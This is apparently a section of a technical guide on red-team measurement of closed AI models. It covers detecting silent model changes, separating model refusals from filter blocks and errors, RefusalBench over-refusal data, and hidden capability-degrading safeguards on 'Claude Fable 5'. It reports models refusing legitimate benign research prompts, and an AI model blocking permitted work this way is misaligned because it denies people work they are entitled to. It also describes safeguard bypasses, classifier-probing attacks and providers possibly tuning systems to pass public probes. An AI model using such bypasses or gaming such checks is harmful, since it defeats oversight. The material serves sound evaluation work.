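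Suppose the system refused 10% of the sensitive controls in March, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 15% in April. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the rise (the test's power), the number of requests needed in each month is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the square bracket is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2175, and dividing by 0.05² gives 87. Multiplying by (1.96 + 0.84)² gives about 680 requests in each of March and April. Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 200 requests a month, and detecting a rise to 12% would take about 3,800.

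The formula assumes independent requests, but a tester might send 20 prompts 34 times each. If an update makes the system always refuse two prompts it used to answer, the refusal rate on this set rises by ten percentage points. That change is real, but it is weak evidence about requests in general, and repeating the same 20 prompts more times would not strengthen it. Repeats also add no information if the provider returns a stored answer.

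Frequent checks produce false alarms. Running an independent test at the 5% level every day for 30 days gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by 30 keeps the overall risk below 5%, but roughly doubles the requests needed per period, to about 1,380.

### Comparing the text of the answers

Refusal rates leave out most of what the system returns. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that uses the full text. The tester collects two sets of answers to the same prompts and checks whether they could have come from the same distribution.

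The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, depends on a measure of similarity between answers. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two March answers to a prompt match at 20 of 50 positions, two April answers also match at 20, and a March answer matches an April answer at 17. Leaving out a scaling factor, the statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. It would be close to zero if nothing had changed.

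To see whether 6 is large, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the statistic, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of open models. It was weaker when it compared characters instead of tokens, as it must for the many APIs that return only text. Even then, it almost always detected a switch to a different model, though its power was only about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

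### Tracking probabilities and near-ties

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and averaged each candidate token's log-probability over ten requests. To compare two periods, they took the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then averaged these differences across tokens. They judged the size of the result by random reshuffling, as in model equality testing.

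The method scored an AUC of 0.915 on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, while model equality testing scored 0.670. The AUC is the probability that a test ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 commercial endpoints, but they had no independent record of what the providers had done. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but would not give details. Access is also an obstacle, since only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

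For endpoints that return only text, Chauvin and colleagues later proposed looking for prompts where two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely. At zero temperature, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that one token appears every time.

The tester finds these prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those whose replies vary. The researchers sampled five such prompts 50 times each as a baseline and three times each at every later check. If two tokens are exactly tied, three replies will match by chance one time in four, so matching replies to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would each give three matching replies by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

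This method reached an AUC of 0.9 on a related set of altered models, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. A 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The trial covered cheap endpoints. Many of the models that red-teamers most want to test produce hidden reasoning before their visible answer, and the method fails on such models because the tester never sees the first token.

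### Tests that need the model's weights

Two other methods compare an API with a local copy of the model. The first, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), takes one API answer and 100 local answers to each of 100 prompts. It scores each answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, where a token's rank is its position in the local model's list of likely next tokens. For each prompt, the position of the API answer's score among the 100 local scores gives a number between 0 and 1.

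If the models are the same, these 100 numbers should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic, a standard measure, adds up the squared gaps between the sorted numbers and evenly spaced ones. Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over shares of substituted answers from none to all. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden instructions designed to remove a model's safeguards, 0.39 to 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits per weight, and only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit versions.

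Honest providers also differ in their temperatures, default instructions and penalties for repetition, and a test that treats every difference as fraud will accuse some of them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for this by looking at individual answers that remain strange after an adjustment for the whole batch. They run each API answer through the claimed model and calculate

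*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. The model's own probabilities give the expected surprise and its standard deviation, and an answer's *z* value is the number of standard deviations by which its surprise exceeds the expected value. Because a different temperature shifts the *z* values of all the answers together, the method sets the temperature so that they add up to roughly zero. It then counts the answers with *z* above 3. Running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations gave an alarm threshold of 5 to 8 answers out of 200.

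An *API-TAIL* audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. When another model supplied 10% of the answers, the audit's power, or chance of detecting the substitution, was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. With the same allowance for honest variation, the rank test and model equality testing had no power in the main 10% comparisons. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, *API-TAIL*'s power never rose above 7%.

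| Method | Statistic | Access needed | Cost | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control prompts | Difference in refusal rates | Text and status fields | About 680 requests per period | 80% for a rise from 10% to 15% (calculated) |
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Similarity within and between two sets of answers | Text, plus a reference set | Under $1 per audit | Median 77.4% |
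| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | Difference in average log-probabilities | Log-probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | AUC 0.915 |
| Near-tied prompts (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | Change in the mix of first tokens | Visible first token | $2.20 a year, hourly | AUC 0.9 |
| Rank-based uniformity (Zhu and colleagues) | Unevenness of ranks | Text and the model's weights | 100 API calls and 10,000 local answers | 0.05 to 0.90 on average, depending on the change |
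| Likelihood tail (*API-TAIL*) | Number of answers with *z* above 3 | Text and the model's weights | Under $0.16 and up to 8 processor minutes | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, for 10% substitution |

### The limit for closed models

Nobody outside the provider has the weights of a closed model, so an outside tester can't run the last two tests in the table. Model equality testing still works if the reference set comes from the same endpoint at an earlier date, and the two tracking methods were designed for that comparison. These three methods can show that the endpoint changed between March and April, but not that it served the advertised model in March. A second endpoint for the same model can also serve as a reference, but the tester knows no more about which model it runs.

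Testers therefore have to collect the baseline on the first day of testing, before anyone has a reason to suspect a change. A few hundred answers to harmless prompts cost little to collect, but testers can't get them from the original version once it has been replaced.

Cai and colleagues found that software checks were unreliable even when the auditor had a reference copy. Classifiers trained to tell a compressed model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Prompting a model for its identity revealed its family at best. Its answers about its size or compression were correct less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could make it output a false identity. Compression barely changed benchmark scores, and a dishonest provider could recognise benchmark questions and send them to the real model.

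The power of model equality testing also fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, when a compressed copy supplied only 20% of the answers. For smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed copy. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power of 77.4%, but their figure covered other kinds of change as well. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method reliably catches a determined provider. Most red-teamers worry more about routine updates than about fraud, but a gradual rollout that has reached a fifth of requests could be just as hard to detect.

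### Reading alarms and silence

An alarm shows that something changed, but the cause may not be the model. *API-TAIL* flagged one endpoint, whose provider openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% to 99% of audits. Chauvin and colleagues say that log-probability tracking cannot distinguish a new model from new infrastructure.

Chance is the easiest explanation to check, because the tester can draw a fresh sample and see whether the difference is still there. In a 23-day trial, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the new behaviour lasted at least four days.

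The control prompts can then help separate the other causes. Retraining usually also changes a model's answers on topics it did not target. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, their test could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. So if refusals of sensitive prompts rise while a test that can detect small changes finds no difference in the answers to harmless prompts, a new filter or a lower threshold is more likely than a retrained model. A rise in status codes for blocked responses would be further evidence of this. If answers to both harmless and sensitive prompts change, the provider may have changed the model, its hidden instructions or the serving setup, and testers can rarely tell which from the text alone. A jump in response times on the same day would suggest the serving setup.

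The tester's account is another possible cause, since weeks of attack traffic can lead the provider to restrict it. A simple way to check is to send the same controls from a second account that never sends attacks. If refusals increase only on the first account, the provider is probably treating that account differently.

If an alarm occurs during a red-team test, the tester should not combine the results from before and after it into a single attack success rate. They can report two rates with their dates, or repeat the earlier attempts on the new system.

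If the test detects no change, there may still have been one that was too small to detect or that did not affect the control prompts. With 680 control requests per period, the test would miss a rise in refusals from 10% to 12% almost four times in five. It would also miss a new filter that blocks only questions about explosives if the control prompts were about car theft. The controls should therefore include prompts close to the behaviour under test.

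### Tying a finding to a system

In ordinary software security, a report of a flaw names the affected versions, and anyone can check whether they have one of them. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that AI lacks an equivalent. They propose "referential security", which would let later readers establish which system a safety claim was about. They call a claim bound if its identifier leads to the same configuration everywhere the claim is meant to apply, for example across dates, regions and accounts. Otherwise the claim is unbound, even if it was true of the system the researchers tested.

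If a second team cannot reproduce the immobiliser instructions that the first team reported, the first team may have been wrong, the second may have used a different method, or the provider may have changed the system. Nobody can tell which if the original claim is not tied to a recorded version.

The strongest remedy Cai and colleagues propose is attestation. The provider would run the model inside protected hardware that signs each response together with a record of the weights and configuration, so any change would produce a different record. In their test on a small open model, such hardware processed about 3% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests. But attestation requires the provider's cooperation and a system for managing the signing keys, which AI services do not yet have.

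Outsiders can instead keep probing the API and compare its behaviour over time. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some probes private and publishing the rest so that others can repeat the check. If results on the public probes stay stable while those on the private ones change, the provider may have tuned the system to pass the public ones. Even this method gives only a probability that the system is the same. For now, a careful claim about a closed model includes the snapshot, access route, account type, region and dates, along with the results of the control prompts over that period.

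## Telling model refusals from filter blocks and technical failures

An attack attempt can fail for several reasons, even when the endpoint has not changed. In a hypothetical test, someone sends each of 200 prompts to a closed model five times. Of the 1,000 requests, 20 end in transport errors such as timeouts, 294 return a status field that signals a filter block before any text arrives, and 686 return text. An automated judge flags 84 of the 686 text responses as successful attacks.

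Software that records only success or failure would log 916 failures. In some of these, the model wrote a refusal, and in others it gave a harmless answer. In 294 cases a filter intervened, and in 20 the model may never have received the request.

### Sorting each response

A tester can label every response by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first yes.

| Question | Label |
|---|---|
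| Does an error or status field name a content policy or safety filter? | Signalled filter block |
| Did the request fail for another reason, such as a timeout, a rate limit or an overloaded server? | Transport error |
| Did the request complete without returning any text? | Unexplained empty response |
| Does the text decline or deflect, and provide nothing the request asked for? | Model refusal |
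| Does the text provide only part of what the request asked for? | Partial answer |
| Does the text address the whole request? | Substantive answer |

The judge still has to decide whether an answer meets the success criteria. A substantive answer to a badly chosen prompt may be harmless, and a partial answer may contain the one dangerous step.

Anthropic advises customers to discard the partial text when a filter interrupts an answer, which makes sense for a product but not for a red-team test. If the first half of the immobiliser instructions reached the tester, an attacker would have got it too. The tester should label the response as a block, save the partial text and send it to the judge.

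Some errors concern the customer's account rather than the content of the request. The tester should log these separately and pause the test, because every later attempt would measure the account restriction.

Empty responses are the easiest to mislabel. A filter may have removed the text without any notice in the response, or the model may have used its entire output token limit on hidden reasoning before it began to answer. The stop reason and token counts sometimes identify the cause. If they don't, testers should label the response as empty with an unknown cause, because counting it as a refusal would assume that the model declined to answer.

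The label "model refusal" is also provisional, since the text may be a stock apology from the provider's software. A model's own wording usually varies, so the same sentence in reply to unrelated prompts may indicate a stock message, though some models also repeat one short refusal.

Partial answers are hard to classify when a response starts with a refusal and then supplies the content anyway. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) graded answers to risky biomedical requests on four levels: refusal, general concepts, specific technical detail and a complete workflow. Refusal language did not lower the grade if technical detail followed it. Under this rule, a reply that declines to discuss immobilisers and then names the tool and the first two steps would count as a partial answer. The paper's automated grader matched human annotators on 91% of 250 responses, though it was less reliable at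 telling neighbouring levels apart.

### Status fields in four interfaces

Each web response includes an HTTP status code, which is 200 for success and 400 or above for an error.

| Interface | Signal of a block or refusal | Left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Status 200 with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy category | What the model would have written; the policy area, if the category is empty |
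| Google (Gemini) | A block reason attached to the prompt, or the finish reason "SAFETY" | The blocked content |
| OpenAI | The finish reason "content_filter", or text in a separate refusal field | What the model would have written, if a filter stopped it |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Status 400 with a message that the prompt triggered the content policy | How the model would have answered |

Anthropic lists five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general one for everything else. The category can also be permanently empty. Most refusals come with a plain-English explanation, but its wording may change, so testers should not sort responses by it. When a customer submits requests as a batch, the results list a refused request as "succeeded".

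Outsiders can roughly infer the accuracy of Anthropic's classifiers from its billing rules. When a request is refused before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in the biology, competing models and reasoning extraction categories, where it measures few false positives. It does not charge in the cyber and general categories, which suggests that false positives are more common there. A block in the cyber category is therefore weaker evidence that the request was harmful than a block in a category Anthropic charges for.

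The entries for Google and OpenAI are the fields that *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) used to detect refusals. Erdem's software labeled them all "refused".

In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their safety rules and then checked whether they followed them. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest consistency score, 0.80, compared with 0.25 to 0.55 for the others. But when Azure's filter blocked a harmful question before it reached o4-mini, Mittal's software counted the block as a refusal by the model. Each such block could raise the model's consistency score without providing any evidence of how the model behaves. The software flagged these blocks in its records, so researchers who have the data can recalculate the score without them. The software also counted any reply under 30 characters as a refusal,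 which would include an empty reply.

### Overloaded servers recorded as refusals

Erdem's study shows how much a wrong label can distort a result. Four models each attacked a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times, and an early draft gave Claude Sonnet 4 a refusal rate of 42%. Erdem then checked the full logs and found that all 91 recorded refusals were messages that Anthropic's servers were overloaded. The software had labelled every HTTP error from Anthropic as a refusal, except rate limits, which it retried.

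The mistake also cut runs short, because the software ended a run after an apparent refusal at the third step or later. Overload errors ended 39 of Claude's 100 runs this way, and in the other 61 Claude broke into all three services on the server. Claude therefore completed 61% of all runs, or 100% of the uninterrupted ones.

A search of Claude's logs for phrases such as "I cannot" found no refusals. This doesn't show that Claude accepts such requests in general, because the prompt described the attack as an authorised security test, and the software repeated that assurance if a model declined in the first two steps.

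On Anthropic's current interface, Erdem's original rule would still count overloads as refusals, and it would miss classifier refusals because they arrive with status 200. Transport errors can also cluster in time, as Erdem's did during one capacity problem at Anthropic. If a tester compares two systems on different days, one may lose far more attempts than the other for reasons unrelated to safety.

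### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals on a much larger scale. It tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of work on three proteins. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. In the dual-use version, the same knowledge could serve medicine or weapons. All three versions have a legitimate research purpose.

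Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt to each model five times, with the same short system prompt, and language models classified most of the 13,389 responses. They expected a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of attempts on a separate control set of 15 prompts, which asked for practical help with making something more harmful and mentioned no medical or defensive purpose.

The table gives refusal rates for ten of the models.

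| Model | Provider | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Control refusals, of 75 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75 |
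| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 75 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1 |

Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Eight models refused more than 95% of control attempts, while Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused one in 75. The provider's home region did not predict refusals on benign prompts, but the panel was too small to rule out a moderate effect and included only one European model.

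Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model tells risky requests from ordinary ones by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, about 79 percentage points. A high refusal rate did not mean that a model could make the distinction, since Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything and had a difference of only 4 points. For Claude Opus, the difference fell from about 67 points in versions 4.5 and 4.6 to 23 in version 4.7, entirely because the newer version refused more benign prompts. The measure treats every dual-use refusal as correct, although those prompts describe legitimate research. The researchers accept that they would need expert reviewers to judge which of these refusals were warranted.

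Binary refusal rates also don't show partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro directly refused only 6% of dual-use attempts, but 64% of its responses gave partial help with caveats or omissions. Nine of 18 models had a low refusal rate but partially answered at least a tenth of the dual-use attempts. The study did not assess whether these answers were dangerous.

### The odds ratio of 21

In their main result, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others, after adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk. The odds of refusal are the probability that a model refuses divided by the probability that it doesn't.

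They give a 95% confidence interval for this ratio of 14.6 to 30.3 when allowing for similar responses to the same prompt, and 5.7 to 77.6 when allowing for similar responses from the same model. The wider interval is better suited to comparing providers because the 12,684 responses in the analysis came from only 18 models, and repeating the prompts more often would not have added another provider.

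The odds ratio of 21 compares odds of refusal rather than refusal rates, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic's models refused 21 times as often. On benign prompts they refused 43.8% of attempts and the other models refused 12.9%, a rate 3.4 times as high but an odds ratio of about 5. On borderline prompts the rates were 93.1% and 16.5%, an odds ratio of about 68. Anthropic's models refused every dual-use attempt, so the odds ratio for those prompts isn't finite. The figure of 21 summarises these three very different gaps, and it falls to 12.9 without the dual-use prompts.

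### Model or access path?

Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's access path, their term for the whole deployed system rather than the model alone. Their main evidence is that 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) carry the same reason code, "safety policy". They take this as a sign of a few standard refusal messages, because a model that considered each case would probably give varied reasons.

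The code is weaker evidence than it looks because the judges did not always assign it. They normally chose a reason for each refusal, but when a response carried a "content filtered" marker, the researchers' software skipped them and assigned the code "safety policy". All the Anthropic refusals on the control set carried this marker, as did the vast majority in a follow-up test. If the main test was similar, the 99.8% largely reflects this labelling rule. The paper nevertheless describes the code as the judges' verdict.

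The marker would be better evidence of a filter, but the paper does not report how many of the 2,218 refusals carried it. The paper also attributes the marker to Amazon's Bedrock service in one passage, the gateway OpenRouter in another and Anthropic's own API in a third. If the marker came from Anthropic's "refusal" stop reason, it may also have appeared on refusals by the model, which Anthropic's June 2026 guide put under the same stop reason.

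The follow-up test tried four other versions of the system prompt on 36 of the prompts and five models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94% and 100% of attempts under all four, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 81% and 87%. Amazon's Nova Pro ranged from 0% to 87%. Weidener and colleagues interpret the Anthropic models' stable refusal rates as a sign of a filter that runs before the model and depends little on the system prompt.

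A strictly trained model could be just as stable. Nova Pro's jump came entirely from the system prompt version with an instruction to refuse when in doubt. Under the other three versions, Nova Pro and Mistral Large 3 refused nothing, and that stability does not suggest a filter. The Anthropic models already refused every borderline and dual-use attempt, so the strict instruction could not raise their refusal rates on those. However, Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign prompts rose from 42% to 62% when the system prompt described the user as a qualified researcher. Either the model or a filter that reads the system prompt could have caused that rise.

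The refusal rates are a stronger clue that the models share a filter. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave the same majority verdict on all 141 prompts, and Sonnet 4.6 was within about a percentage point of both at every level of risk. Similar refusal training might also produce such close results, but a shared filter that decided most cases would be a simpler explanation. The jump in refusals of benign prompts with Opus 4.7 fits either explanation, because Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and policy area.

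RefusalBench therefore gives good evidence that researchers who used Anthropic's models met far more refusals, and reasonable evidence that a filter caused many of them, but it cannot show how the models would respond without the filter. Weidener and colleagues say that finding the mechanism will require tests that separate the parts of the API.

Their definition of a refusal also varies. The methods section counts direct refusals and "non-responsive" replies, while the main results count direct and indirect refusals. Adding non-responsive replies to the main definition raises the overall rate only from 30.2% to 31.5%. The difference was much larger in the follow-up, where DeepSeek R1 with no system prompt appeared to refuse 93% of attempts when non-responsive replies counted as refusals, and 15% when they didn't. One of the judges had labelled long technical answers as non-responsive. The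 researchers noticed this and used the stricter definition there.

### Blocks on harmless requests

Filters can largely determine a result even when nobody is attacking the model. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on logic puzzles hidden in old letters, receipts and logbooks. A content filter stopped 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's 600 attempts, and one more failed in transport. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for recovering the facts on the 14 puzzles it answered.

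If every missing answer counts as zero, the model's score is 0.023 and it ranks last of the 25. Eisner still lists that figure but treats it as a lower bound and publishes the numbers of filtered, failed, invalid and answered attempts. The counts also show that GPT-6 Astra lost 50 attempts to transport failures and none to filters, so its missing answers are not evidence about safeguards.

The 14 answers also do not show that Claude Fable 5.1 would have scored above 0.9 on the other puzzles, because the answers that got through the filter were not a random sample. Several of the 14 puzzles were among the hardest in the set, which counts against the idea that only easy ones got through. The form of the request can affect what a filter blocks. Claude Opus 5 returned no answers to the 120 puzzles written in formal notation but answered many of those written as prose.

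A red-teamer who saw the same 585 blocks might make the opposite mistake and count them as safe responses, which would make the model look well trained. Counting them as failures in a capability test would make it look weak. In both cases, the model's behaviour on the blocked requests is unknown.

Many studies cannot count how many requests filters blocked. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models with TEMPEST, an automated attack that adapts its requests over several turns of conversation. The attack succeeded on 42% to 100% of the test goals, depending on the model. Young accessed the models through a cloud routing service and says that the study cannot distinguish the models' own safeguards from any that providers added to their APIs.

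This limits what we can conclude from one of the study's main comparisons. The attack succeeded on 97% of goals with the standard version of Kimi K2 and on 42% with the version that reasons before it answers. Young attributes the difference to the reasoning. That may be right, but a stricter filter on the second version could produce the same result, and the study had no way to detect one.

### Choosing the denominator

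After sorting the responses, the tester must decide which ones to include in the attack success rate. In BioDisclose, Zhu, Liu and Gu counted a blocked request as safe because they wanted to measure what an attacker could get from the deployed system. They also reported the blocks separately and recalculated the rates without them.

One test sent 480 prompts to each of five systems. With GPT-5.6-Sol, the provider blocked 93 requests, and 103 responses contained specific technical detail or more. That is 21.5% of the 480 prompts sent to the system and 26.6% of the 387 responses it generated. GPT-5.6-Sol had the second-lowest rate of the five by either measure.

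BioDisclose recorded no provider blocks for Claude Sonnet 5, whereas Eisner recorded 155 for the same model on harmless puzzles. The two tests used different prompts and may have run under different filter settings. The BioDisclose software may also have missed blocks that arrived as successful responses. Missing them would not change the system's rate, since an empty response counts as safe, but it would make the rate for generated responses too low.

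The same calculation works for the invented log. The three rates below are shares of attempts and use the judge's 84 flags without correcting for its errors.

| Attempts counted | Calculation | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All requests | 84 / 1,000 | 8.4% | The test as run, including technical failures |
| All except transport errors | 84 / 980 | 8.6% | The deployed system |
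| Text responses only | 84 / 686 | 12.2% | The text that reached the tester |

For a claim about the deployed system, 8.6% is the natural main rate to report. Users encounter the filter along with the model, so a block is a real outcome, but a timeout gives no evidence about either. The tester can retry the 20 failed requests if the plan allowed for it in advance and the log keeps the original errors. But repeating blocked requests until one gets through gives the attacker extra attempts.

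The last two rates are linked. Text came back from 686 of the 980 requests that the system handled, or 70%, and the judge flagged 12.2% of those responses:

0.70 × 12.2% = 8.6%

The headline rate changes when either factor does. If the provider tightened the filter so that only half of the requests returned text, and the judge still flagged 12.2% of those responses, the headline rate would fall to 6.1% with no change in the model. A tester who published only the headline rates from before and after might credit the improvement to better refusal training.

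The 12.2% figure is the rate the model would have without its filter only if the blocked requests were as likely to succeed as the others. The filter might instead catch mostly requests that the model would have answered dangerously, or mostly requests that it would have refused anyway. From the log, a tester can only put bounds on how many of the 294 blocked requests would have succeeded. Publishing all the counts lets readers calculate those bounds and choose the denominator that fits their question.

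## Answers rerouted or weakened without notice

All 686 text responses in the invented log carried the name of the model the tester requested. That does not prove that this model wrote them or answered with its full capability. A provider can pass a request to a weaker model, or keep the requested model and make its answer worse. Anthropic built both methods into one release in June 2026 but prominently announced only the first.

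### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations. The two share one trained network, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that classifiers would flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, would answer the flagged requests, and users would see a notice each time. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

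According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the API blocks a flagged request and returns a reason unless the developer has switched on a fallback.

The first version of the system card also described a fourth safeguard, which the announcement left out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an online essay, quotes the passage in full. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building training systems for large language models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

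Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. Steering vectors are numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activity as it runs, to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning alters the model by training only a small set of weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

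*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic backed down late on 10 June. Flagged requests about building AI models would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said. It revised the system card on 11 June and listed the change at the front.

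A day later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

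The safeguards changed again on 7 August, when Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower biology classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By then, biology requests that triggered a fallback went to Opus 5.

A tester who logged only the name "claude-fable-5" could therefore have tested at least four different deployed systems between June and August. Some changes happened even faster. On 10 June, the reporter from Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and triggered a downgrade. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

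### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic makes its classifiers block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches mostly harmless material, because the dangerous requests lie further in. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than before, because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

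In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic defended the hidden safeguard by saying that people can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and cause very few false positives. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives an example of such probing, an attack published by the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly rewrites prompts based on whether the classifier flagged the last version. An attack like this gets little feedback if the only sign of a safeguard is a slightly worse answer.

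Anthropic also cited national security. A spokesperson said the safeguards keep adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own AI chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

The essay's main objection is that hidden false positives never get corrected. Anthropic improved earlier classifiers in response to user complaints, but users can't complain about a flag they can't see. Anthropic could also expand the safeguard without outsiders noticing. The essay also asks why, if silence resists attacks better, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks, where misuse seems more serious.

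The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts that visible notices help attackers but still thinks hiding the safeguard was a bad mistake. A safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests can make a far larger share of users suspect every odd answer, and he would rather have visible downgrades in ten times as many cases. He also points out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see. That is true of ordinary refusal training, but such training is part of the model everyone gets, while the hidden safeguard weakened the model for selected requests.

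The secrecy may have helped security, but it hindered measurement. Outside testers have the same access as attackers, so withholding feedback from attackers also withholds it from testers. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the 0.03% figure, and the public learned of the safeguard because Anthropic chose to describe it.

### Two models under one name

The visible safeguards immediately caused trouble for evaluators. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before launch with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the difficulties that several other evaluators had. The share of a test that Fable 5 declined varied greatly.

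| Test | Evaluator | Share declined |
|---|---|---:|
| GDPval-AA (professional work tasks) | Artificial Analysis | 2% of tasks |
| Intelligence Index (ten benchmarks) | Artificial Analysis | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Artificial Analysis | 9% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | Anthropic | 20.9% of trials |
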